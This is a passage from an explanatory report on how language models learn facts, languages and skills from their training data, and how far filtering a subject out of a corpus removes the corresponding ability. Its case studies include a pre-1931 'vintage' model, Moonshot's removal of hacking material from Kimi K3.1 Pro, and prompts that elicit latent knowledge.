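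A developer can therefore change what a model learns from one source by changing the text around it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to 2-fold. They suggest that putting a site's domain name at the top of each page would work the same way.

### Why a small share can teach nothing

The junk in that experiment was almost unlearnable, whereas ordinary web text is full of patterns worth learning and so takes up more of a model's capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and varied the biographies' share of the mix. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up between 10 and 25 per cent of its training text. Above 30 per cent,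 its accuracy climbed steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, given 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30 per cent of the mix and reached 80 per cent accuracy when they made up 40 per cent.

At a share of 20 per cent, the team trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li's models had reached capacity after 1,000 exposures.

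Gu and colleagues explain the jump by treating a well-trained model as an ideal learner with a fixed number of bits to spend. Let r be the biographies' share of the mix. Training tries to reduce

total loss = r × (loss on the biographies) + (1 − r) × (loss on web text)

where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If every fact comes up equally often within the biographies, with frequency p, then each bit spent on facts lowers the total by the same amount, r × p, until the model has stored them all. Web text gives diminishing returns. Its loss falls with the capacity M spent on it roughly as A × M^(−α) plus a constant, so the next bit lowers the total by

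(1 − r) × α × A × M^(−α−1)

which shrinks as M grows. The ideal learner puts each bit where it lowers the total most. It therefore spends everything on web text until the gain there has fallen to r × p, and then spends everything on the facts until it has them all.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first unit of capacity used on web text is worth 10, the second 5, the third 3.3, and the kth 10/k. Each unit used on facts is worth 2.2, and three units can hold all the facts. A model with four units uses them all on web text, because even the fourth is worth 2.5 there. A model with seven units uses four on web text and three on the facts, so it learns them all. If the facts' share of the training mix falls until a unit used on them is worth only 1.4, the seven-unit model learns none of them, because even its seventh unit is worth 1.43 on web text. Training for longer on the same mix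 does not change these values.

The jump is this sharp because all the facts are equally common, so they become worth learning at the same point. In real text, some facts are more common than others, so they cross the threshold at different points. This would produce a smooth curve like the one Kandpal and colleagues found, even if each fact had a sharp threshold.

The theory also led Gu and colleagues to try removing some of the facts from the training data. When they kept about 56 per cent of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated those more often, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 39.8 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent, accuracy was again near zero.

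A skill can have a threshold too. The team replaced the web pages about slopes in a mathematics corpus with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, and saw the same kind of jump. So the difference between languages and facts depends on how much each stored bit improves the model's predictions. A rule of French grammar helps predict nearly every French sentence, while the rule for a slope helps only on pages that calculate one.

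### Larger models learn rarer facts

The theory predicts that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact falls with model size M as 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues tested this with 10,000 biographies of varying frequency, which together made up 1 per cent of the training text. They measured an exponent of 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. Three families of published models, Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, showed the same general pattern on questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The team could not count how often each fact occurred in those models' training data, so they used Wikipedia page views as a proxy.

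Li's tests extend to much larger and newer models. He asked them about 1,400 facts in seven grades of obscurity, up to the research field of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations. Across 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among the models he used to compare release dates, which came out between September 2023 and June 2026, the date made no significant difference after he controlled for size. If factual recall at a given size had improved as fast as reasoning, scores would have risen by about 15 points a year. The data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a gain of about 4 points a year.

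Li counted refusals to answer as failures and found that some newer models refuse more often. That could hide a modest improvement but is unlikely to hide one of 15 points a year, so better training methods seem to have improved skills far more than recall of obscure facts.

### Languages with little text

If languages need less text than facts, a strong model should translate fairly well even from languages with a small presence online. Enis and Hopkins (2024), in *From LLM to NMT*, tested this with Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. They had it translate between English and 36 other languages, 21 of which had fewer than a million sentence pairs available for training translation systems, and compared it with Google Translate and NLLB-54B, a dedicated translation model from Meta.

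Enis and Hopkins first used FLORES-200, a public set of professionally translated sentences, but suspected that Claude had seen it in training. So they built a second test from BBC articles published after Claude's training data ended, matching articles across languages partly by their pictures. When translating into English, Claude did 1 to 2 percentage points better relative to Google Translate and NLLB on FLORES-200 than on the BBC sentences. The gap between those two systems barely changed. They took this as a sign that the public test had leaked into Claude's training data.

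They then tested whether Claude's score relative to NLLB's rose with the number of Wikipedia articles in a language. Eight earlier language models, including GPT-4, fell further behind NLLB the less text a language had. When Claude translated into English, its relative score had no significant relationship with the number of articles.

NLLB also does worse in languages with little text, so the comparison shows only that Claude's quality fell off about as slowly as a dedicated system's. The size of a language's Wikipedia is also only a rough guide to how much of that language Claude was trained on, since Anthropic has not published its training data. The result held only for translation into English, where Claude beat NLLB for 56 per cent of languages, compared with 33 per cent for translation out of English. GPT-2, on a much smaller scale, was also weaker at translating out of English.

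Newer models still show a large gap between languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate English passages through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another model judged how much of the meaning had survived. These are the percentages of passages that passed, for three of the 22 model versions they tested:

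| Model | Chains of well-resourced languages | Chains with low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B (without extended reasoning) | 89.0 | 32.0 |
| Kimi-K2 (without extended reasoning) | 68.7 | 0.5 |

Gemma had the second-best score on the low-resource chains, and many of the other models scored close to zero. A chain is a hard test because one bad translation spoils the whole passage. If each of the five translations had an independent 90 per cent chance of preserving the meaning, only 59 per cent of passages would keep their meaning to the end. Gemini-3-Flash may therefore handle most single translations on these chains well. It scored 78.5 on the African chain, which included Hausa and Amharic, and 40.0 on the South American chain, which included Quechua and Guarani.

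Tests of single translations give conflicting results about how good the newest models are. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), GPT-5.2-chat's translations beat NLLB's in 94.8 per cent of comparisons across 40 languages. The judge, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model and may have favoured a related model's phrasing. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) used BLEU and a variant of chrF instead, and found language models generally uncompetitive with dedicated systems in low-resource languages, though GPT-5.4 scored highest when translating into Burmese and Kinyarwanda. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating into Dinka, a language of South Sudan, which is close to GPT-2's score in French.

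The amount of text is only part of the difficulty. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in their survey of research on rare knowledge, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that vocabularies built mainly for English split words from less common languages into many small pieces, which makes the patterns of those languages harder to learn. A model may therefore learn less from a million words of Amharic than from a million words of Dutch.

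### What a filter has to remove

The residue formula gives the amount of text a filter leaves, but the effect of that text depends on how often it repeats the same facts. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of the documents on a subject. A fact that appeared in 10,000 documents would still appear in 100, and BLOOM answered a quarter of the questions whose facts appeared in only about 10. Most models would probably not learn a fact that appeared in 100 documents, because only one would remain. The same filter could remove a subject's obscure details while leaving enough text for a model to learn its best-known facts.

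A subject is more like a language in this respect if its documents keep explaining the same few methods. Each document that gets past the filter explains those methods again, often in different words, and that kind of repetition made facts retrievable in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. If each document instead records something different, such as the test results for one material, a model may learn very little from the same amount of remaining text.

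Larger models need more thorough filtering. If the threshold keeps falling at the rate Gu and colleagues measured, a filter for a model ten times larger would have to leave about one-fourteenth as much text to keep the same facts out. Recall of 99 per cent, for example, would have to rise to about 99.93 per cent. Trials on small models could also mislead a developer, because a small model may learn nothing from leftover text that a large one could learn from.

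## Abilities a model builds from text on other subjects

Even if a filter removed every page on a subject, a model might still gain some ability in it from text on other subjects. This is hard to measure in a model trained on the web, because the filter may have missed a few relevant pages. One way to avoid this problem is to train a model only on text written before the subject existed.

### A model of 1930 tries Python

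Levine and colleagues took this approach with talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they announced in April 2026. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cut-off because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Other groups have built "vintage" models, including Ranke-4B and Mr. Chatterbox, but the team knows of none as large as talkie. Electronic computers came more than a decade after the cut-off, so the corpus should contain no programming.

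To see whether such a model could still learn to program, the team trained vintage models of different sizes and paired each with a modern model of the same design, trained on web text that included code. They tested all the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. Each problem gives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Because the vintage models had never seen Python, the prompt also included several randomly chosen Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if at least one attempt worked.

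A hundred attempts is generous. If a model has probability p of succeeding on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Given 100 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds on 1 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and a model that succeeds on 3 per cent almost always does. The test can therefore detect an ability that is far too unreliable to be useful.

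Even so, the vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though their scores rose slowly but steadily with model size. Every correct solution they produced was either a single line, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

Levine and colleagues printed the model's solution to a problem called decode_shift. The prompt contained a function that encodes a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The function turns a letter into a number from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z", adds 5, takes the remainder after dividing by 26, and turns the result back into a letter. For example, "x" is 23, which becomes 28, leaving a remainder of 2, so the function returns "c". The model had to write a function that reverses this. It copied the original and changed one character, replacing the plus sign before the 5 with a minus sign. The new function turns "c"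 from 2 into −3, which leaves a remainder of 23, so it returns "x".

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, since people had written about both ciphers and the arithmetic of remainders long before 1931, but the evidence is weak. The copied line contains three plus and minus signs, so a model that flipped one at random would be right a third of the time and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. The edit also works only because of a Python convention that talkie could not have read about. Dividing −3 by 26 leaves a remainder of 23 in Python but −3 in the programming language C, where the same edit would fail on the letters "a" to "e".

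The model got all its Python from the prompt, much as a model can learn some of an unfamiliar human language from a grammar book in the prompt. The old text contributed at most the idea of reversing a step. A ten-line program unlike any of the examples would be much stronger evidence, and a larger model might produce one. In April 2026 the team was training a vintage model at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. The team estimated it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

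### Skills that survive a change of century

The team also compared talkie with a full-sized model that had the same architecture and was trained with the same amount of computing, but on FineWeb, a modern web corpus. The two did about equally well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did clearly worse on tests of knowledge, partly because many of the questions made no sense from the standpoint of 1930. Removing those questions roughly halved the gap.

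Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap arises because old newspapers and law reports cover different subjects from the web, and because the old text is of lower quality. Nothing published in 1930 was digital, so software had to transcribe it from scanned pages, which introduced errors. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the Emerald City appears as "Emerald Cit4". The team measured the effect of such errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same books. For a given amount of computing, models trained on text from conventional scanning software achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of those trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

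Despite a handicap of that size, talkie performed about as well as its twin in language and numeracy. Replacing nearly the whole corpus with text from another era seems to have deprived it of many facts but few basic skills. This would be expected if almost any large body of English teaches those skills.

### How later facts reached talkie

The claim that talkie's training data contained nothing about a subject depends on the date filter, which let some later text through. In one printed exchange, a user asks who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he signed. talkie names Franklin D. Roosevelt and lists three acts. The name alone is weak evidence of a leak, because Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930 and a model might guess that he would rise further. But no one could have guessed the titles of the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency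 Banking Act. talkie dates both to 1935, but Congress passed them in 1933. A model trained on only a few mentions of these laws might well learn their names and get their dates wrong.

Later text can get into an old corpus when a library records the wrong date for a modern document, or when an old book carries a later editor's introduction or footnotes. The team's filter looked for anachronistic words and phrases but judged each document as a whole, so it could easily pass a long novel from 1890 with a two-page introduction from 1950, just as language filters pass English pages with some French in them. If only one token in 10,000 came from after 1930, talkie would have been trained on 26 million such tokens.

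An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Larger models can learn rarer facts from the same text, which may explain the difference.

The leak makes one of the team's other experiments harder to interpret. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was under talkie. Descriptions of events after 1930 were more improbable, and the increase was most pronounced for the 1950s and 1960s before levelling off. The smaller increase for the 1930s and 1940s may mean that those events were still fairly predictable from earlier text, or that talkie was trained on text about them.

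The Python solutions were so simple that the examples in the prompt seem enough to account for them. Leaked text is another possible explanation. An editor's introduction from 1950 would not contain any Python, which dates from 1991, but a misdated modern document might. Since larger models learn more from small amounts of text, a little leaked code could also produce scores that rise slowly with size.

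Modern influences can also reach talkie in ways that no date filter covers. The most accurate scanning software now uses modern AI models, which sometimes insert modern facts into the transcription, so the team is developing its own software. To teach talkie to converse, the team fine-tuned it on etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works instead of modern chat transcripts. It then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate talkie's replies and trained talkie towards the higher-rated ones. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version replied in lists typical of modern web articles.

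### Inferring a fact from scattered records

The text that a filter leaves in sometimes implies what the filter removed. *Connecting the Dots* tested whether a model can draw such an inference, using the numbered cities described earlier, which were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each city, the researchers generated about 5,000 training examples that gave its distance or direction from another place, nearly always a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. They also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres and rounded it to the nearest hundred, so that the model could not simply match it to a memorised figure.

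A model has to combine many examples to identify City 50337, which stood for Paris. One example puts it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, and another puts it 11,800 kilometres from Santiago. Both fit London equally well, because London's distance from each of those cities is within 50 kilometres of Paris's. A distance from Cairo would help, since Cairo is about 300 kilometres closer to Paris than to London. But the random shifts could make even that distance misleading, so the model needs several such distances to identify Paris reliably.

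The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on these examples and asked which city each number stood for. The copies named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. When asked to pick a common local food from five options, with the four wrong ones taken from nearby countries, they gave the right food a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The fine-tuning data contained no questions about the cities' names, countries or food.

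The models seem to have inferred the cities during training rather than when they were asked about them. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and had it answer without step-by-step reasoning, it did no better than with no examples.

The 56 per cent score, however, comes from favourable cases. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities. GPT-3.5 was so biased towards famous places that the researchers chose famous ones for the main experiment. Each training example also included a note explaining that a GPS company had given the world's cities code numbers, which indicated that the hidden city was real. The model only had to link a new label to a familiar place, which is easier than working out something that had never appeared in its training text in any form.

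The paper's other tasks went further in this respect. In one, the researchers gave simple mathematical functions meaningless names and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on examples that each showed one input and one output. The model could then often write a function's definition, even for unusual functions such as x + 883. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. When the researchers left out the names and mixed two functions together, it performed poorly, though better than chance.

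In another task, each example showed a single flip of a biased coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time with 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers asked for the bias, every model favoured 80 per cent, but models trained on the 80 per cent coin favoured it more strongly. By comparing the strength of this preference across models, the researchers correctly sorted 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4 by the coin they had trained on. The weights therefore held information about the bias, although asking a single model would not have given a reliable answer.

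GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. Its typical error on distances to new cities was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way, because that would take much more complex inferences. Today's models are far more capable, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

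Even a developer who knew about the risk would have difficulty filtering out this kind of evidence. The paper gives the example of a dangerous biological fact that a model might infer from descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. Each description is harmless and useful, and a developer would have to know the inference in advance to see which ones supported it.

### Methods that many documents share

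A model can also carry over a method, such as how to solve an equation. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) traced two models' answers back to their training documents to investigate where such methods come from. The models, from the company Cohere, had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and had learned from the same data. Each answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, which covered two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line, and linear equations.

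An ablation for each of the 5 million documents in the study would have been hopelessly expensive, so Ruis and colleagues estimated each document's effect with a formula:

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

Here L is the model's loss on the document, f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇ is the gradient, which describes how a quantity changes as each weight changes. H describes how the loss on the whole corpus curves around the trained weights. −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and multiplying by ∇f converts that shift into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive influence means the document made the answer more likely. H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute exactly, so the team used an approximation.

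For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer. It appeared in the top 500 documents for 55 per cent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one. Neither figure was likely to approach 100 per cent, because the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data and the team had chosen questions so that each model got half of them wrong. The most influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to the next.

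For mathematical questions, the top 500 documents almost never contained the answer, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to help with many questions of the same type. A document that raised the probability of the right answer to one slope question usually did the same for another with different numbers. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task. For most slope questions, the top 100 documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code.

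Single documents also mattered less for mathematics than for facts. The method for finding a slope appears in many documents, including programs written for other purposes. To remove it from the training data, a developer would have to remove a lot of code and mathematics they want to keep.

These are estimates, and Ruis and colleagues did not check them by retraining the models from scratch. In a smaller check on fine-tuning data, removing the most influential documents lowered accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. The tasks were also easy, and the shared influence was between questions of a single type, so the study doesn't show that learning to calculate slopes helps a model solve equations. The best hint of a broader effect is that code was heavily over-represented among the most influential documents for all the mathematical tasks. But code was over-represented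 among the documents that made the right working less likely as well as among those that made it more likely.

Two later papers looked for broader effects by training models on sequences with structure but no subject. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) used sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used similar data as a warm-up before ordinary training, which improved what the models then learned from language, code and mathematics. A filter based on subject would have no basis for removing such sequences. However, the warm-up only made a subject easier to learn, and the models still needed ordinary text to learn its content.

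### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking into software relies heavily on general programming, so it is a good test of how much a subject filter can achieve when related skills remain. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The company did not want a freely available model to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), it therefore kept general coding but removed cyber-related data from both the training corpus and reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded.

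*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the amount of later training increased. Moonshot traced the problem to security material mixed into general training text and to security tasks included in reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, but practising security tasks is still training in hacking.

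Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, solved 85.7 per cent.

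The score rose by 48 points over K3's and would have risen by 57 without the removal, so the removal reduced the gain by about a sixth. This somewhat understates the effect, because scores near 100 have little room to differ. If all the tasks were equally hard and each model had three independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would be about 13 per cent for K3, 54 per cent for the unfiltered version and 43 per cent for the released one. On that scale, the removal reduced the gain by more than a quarter, which still leaves most of the improvement.

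One possible reason is that the removal was incomplete. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so anything K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was already in the weights. The filter may also have missed material in the later stages. A report of a memory error and the change that fixes it are ordinary programming text, but a reader can also learn from them where such errors occur.

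K3 itself, though, was much weaker at cyberattacks than the leading US models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent in a British and American government assessment, where the leading US models averaged 76.2. If K3's pretraining had supplied most of what the later model needed, K3 could not yet use it. Further training, even on tasks unrelated to security, may have made that possible.

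The other possible reason is that general programming skill was enough. Moonshot's test favours skill over memory, because the model is given the source code and a hint, and the flaws were too recent to appear widely in its training text. It has to read unfamiliar code, guess how the program will behave, try something and fix what went wrong. Ordinary programming tasks teach all of this. Ruis and colleagues found that models learn methods for simple mathematics from a wide range of documents. If the same is true of programming, removing the security examples would leave most of the method in place.

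A modest improvement in programming could still produce a large jump in hacking, because an exploit takes many steps and small gains in reliability at each step compound. If an exploit takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 94.7 per cent of the time will succeed in 34 per cent of cases, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will succeed in 82 per cent. This could explain why the score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks rose only from 55.95 per cent for K3 to 61.2 per cent, while the hacking score more than doubled. However, the improvement should then also help with other long tasks.

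General skill is probably the larger factor. A list of reinforcement learning tasks is much easier to clear of security material than a huge body of text, and the released model still gained 48 points without security tasks. But the published scores cannot separate the effect of general skill from that of security text already in K3's training data. Training a new model from scratch, with security text removed from pretraining too, would help separate the two. If that model also scored around 80 per cent, security text that the filtering missed or that came from earlier training would be an unlikely explanation.

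Testing the model's security knowledge without giving it source code or hints would also help, because the removal should have affected its recall of particular flaws and tools more than its ability to work out an attack. To reduce that ability much further, Moonshot might have to remove some of the general programming tasks too. It would have little incentive to, because programming is one of the model's main selling points. Constantin reports that the model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

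## Prompts that bring out knowledge the model already has

Kimi K3.1 Pro passed most of its hacking tests, so Moonshot could tell that removing security material from its training data had not removed the ability. A low score would have been harder to interpret, because a language model continues a text in whatever way its training made probable, and that continuation may not use what the model knows. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li's models could complete a biography but not answer questions about it.

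Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks the knowledge if models that have it rarely fail. Suppose a developer thinks a filter is as likely to have worked as not, and that a model without the knowledge always fails the test. If a model with the knowledge fails half the time, a failure raises the odds that the filter worked to only 2 to 1. If such a model fails 5 per cent of the time, the odds rise to 20 to 1.

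### Naming the language in PaLM's prompts

PaLM, which had millions of translation pairs in its training corpus, often failed to translate when asked. Briakou and colleagues gave the full 540-billion-parameter model 1,012 English sentences from Wikipedia to translate into each of 44 languages. Their standard prompt was "English:", the sentence, and then the English name of the target language with a colon, such as "French:". To find other wordings, they looked at what came just before translations in PaLM's own training text. These are the results, averaged over all 44 languages and over the 29 with the least text:

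| Wording before the answer | chrF, all languages | Answers in the right language | chrF, low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English name ("French:") | 31.1 | 69.1% | 28.3 |
| Language code ("FR:") | 11.2 | 18.8% | 2.7 |
| The word "translation" in the target language ("Traduction:") | 41.6 | 83.5% | 38.1 |
| Native name ("Français:") | 45.0 | 97.2% | 42.3 |
| English name, with five examples | 50.3 | 99.9% | 47.4 |
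| Native name, with five examples | 50.3 | 99.9% | 47.4 |

Changing "French:" to "Français:" gives the model no new vocabulary or grammar, yet changes of this kind added 14 points on average. Most of the gain came from answering in the right language. If answers in the wrong language had scored zero, the others would have averaged 31.1 ÷ 0.691 = 45.0 with the English names. The same calculation gives 46.3 with the native names, so PaLM would have translated about equally well under either wording whenever it wrote in the right language. (The real difference is probably somewhat larger, because an answer in the wrong language can score a few points for names and shared letters.)

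When translating into English, PaLM answered in English 99.4 per cent of the time with the standard prompt, and the native names lowered its score slightly, from 33.0 to 31.3 BLEU. The problem was therefore mainly that PaLM chose the wrong language to write in, and this happened only when it translated out of English.

Language codes helped in French, German, Spanish and Italian but were useless in the low-resource languages, for which Briakou and colleagues had found no such prompts in the training text. A wording seems to work only if training has linked it to the task, so data curation also affects which prompts bring out an ability. Frequency doesn't fully explain which prompts work best, because languages' English names came before translations more often than their native names did (1,464 times against 981) but worked less well. A native name is itself a word in the target language,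 which probably makes the model more likely to continue in that language.

### Recognising a task and learning it

With five examples in the prompt, the choice of name no longer mattered. The examples must have done more than indicate the language, because they raised the score for translation into English from 33.0 to 37.0 BLEU even though PaLM was already answering in English almost every time. They may have made it clearer that the answer should be a faithful translation of one sentence, or they may have taught the model something about the languages. The first explanation is more likely because five sentence pairs contain very few words, but the experiment can't separate the two.

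Examples in a prompt may teach a model a new task or help it recognise one it already knows. Researchers have tested which by corrupting the examples. In a prompt for sorting film reviews, for instance, they can keep the reviews but assign the labels "positive" and "negative" at random. A model that has to learn the task from the examples should then fail, while one that only has to recognise it should do about as well as before, because the reviews and the two labels still show what kind of answer to give. In 2022 Min and colleagues reported that random labels barely lowered the scores of 12 models, including GPT-3.

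A year later, Pan and colleagues added a test of learning by replacing the labels with arbitrary symbols. A model can't have learned in training that a particular symbol stands for "positive", so it has to work out the rule from the examples. Scores with random labels changed little with model size or the number of examples, but scores with symbols improved with both. So when a large model succeeds after seeing examples, a developer can't assume it already had the ability.

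*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) studied prompts with examples of simple tasks and of tasks that combine them. It found that a model has to recognise the combination and match each skill to the right step. A model could therefore have every skill that a task needs and still fail a test of the whole task.

### An exercise in Ancient Greek

Anyone can see that an answer is in English when it should be in French, but some failures are visible only to people who know the subject. In April 2026 Daniel Filan, who had recently started learning Ancient Greek, noticed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from early in a textbook. Filan challenged people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer out of the model, and described the outcome in *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (Filan, 2026).

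The mistakes were in the accents, which change with the surrounding words. An acute accent on a word's last vowel becomes a grave when another word follows, so Ἑλληνικός ("Greek") becomes Ἑλληνικὸς before λόγος ("word"). Some words gain a second accent before "is" or "are", as when νῆσος ("island") becomes νῆσός. Opus 4.6 made some of these changes but missed others.

Filan had two reasons to think the model knew the rules. It corrected the accents after several hints, but this is weak evidence because Filan knew the answer and could stop giving hints when the model reached it. The better evidence came from translating the passage into English and having Opus 4.6 translate it back, which it did with every accent right, though it made a different mistake, similar to confusing "a" and "an".

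Filan received a little over 20 submissions, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded, even after the offer of a $100 prize. People typically asked the model to check its work, or had it make many attempts and pick the best. Neither approach helped, because the model hardly ever listed accents among the things to check and never produced the right form of some words. One participant got a correct answer from Opus 4.6, but only after Filan revealed the solution.

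The twenty failures were little more evidence that the model didn't know the rules than one failure would have been, because the attempts had a common weakness. If they had been independent tests, each of which a model with the knowledge would fail half the time, they would have multiplied the odds that the model didn't know the rules by about a million. A developer who tests a filtered model with many similar prompts could have the same problem.

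A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, finally solved the exercise. Anthropic released it just over a week after the challenge began. It failed when Filan first tried it, but got everything right on the first attempt after Filan let it reason before answering. Filan guessed that the new model was more capable in general and also split text into tokens in a way that made accents easier to handle. A reader then found that both models split the Greek words in basically the same way, so greater general ability is the likelier explanation.

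It is less clear why Opus 4.6 failed. Filan suspects that the exercise made it write like an English speaker learning Greek, who would find the accents hard. It may also have copied words from the exercise's word list without adapting them. One exception, ἀλλά ("but"), fits this explanation. The model consistently changed its accent, perhaps because ἀλλά nearly always has another word after it in real Greek, and the usual form was familiar enough to override the copying.

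Filan thinks translating the passage into English and back would probably have worked, but nobody tried it. Fine-tuning is another way to bring out knowledge when nobody can supply the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, introduces a method that fine-tunes a model on labels it generated itself.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning changes a model much more than a prompt does, and researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or mostly brings out existing ones. If it only brings out existing ones, the model should still lack knowledge of a subject missing from its pretraining corpus. If it can add abilities, a developer who filters that corpus has to control the later training too.

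Much of the argument is about pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It measures how reliable a model is when k is 1, and also detects rare successes when k is large, as in the Python test of the vintage models, which allowed 100 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original, or base, models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the base model's answers to 25 problems it solved in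 fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

Training can raise a model's average score when it gets one attempt at each problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose, as an invented example, that a base model solves one problem 50 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and that training changes these rates to 90 and 0.01 per cent. The average score with one attempt rises from 25.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, both versions almost certainly solve the first problem, but the chance of solving the second at least once falls from 92 to 2.5 per cent, so the average falls from 96 to 51 per cent.

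Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but taught them no fundamentally new ones. Models trained by distillation, which uses the written reasoning of a stronger model as training data, did better than the base model at every value of k. Unlike a reward for a correct answer, the stronger model's reasoning can contain methods that the model being trained lacks.

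Part of this evidence has weakened. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-tested nine publicly available trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, meaning that it beat its base model with few attempts but fell behind with many, and that result disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length also distorted the results. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model was cut off in 30.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 12.2 per cent for a trained version.

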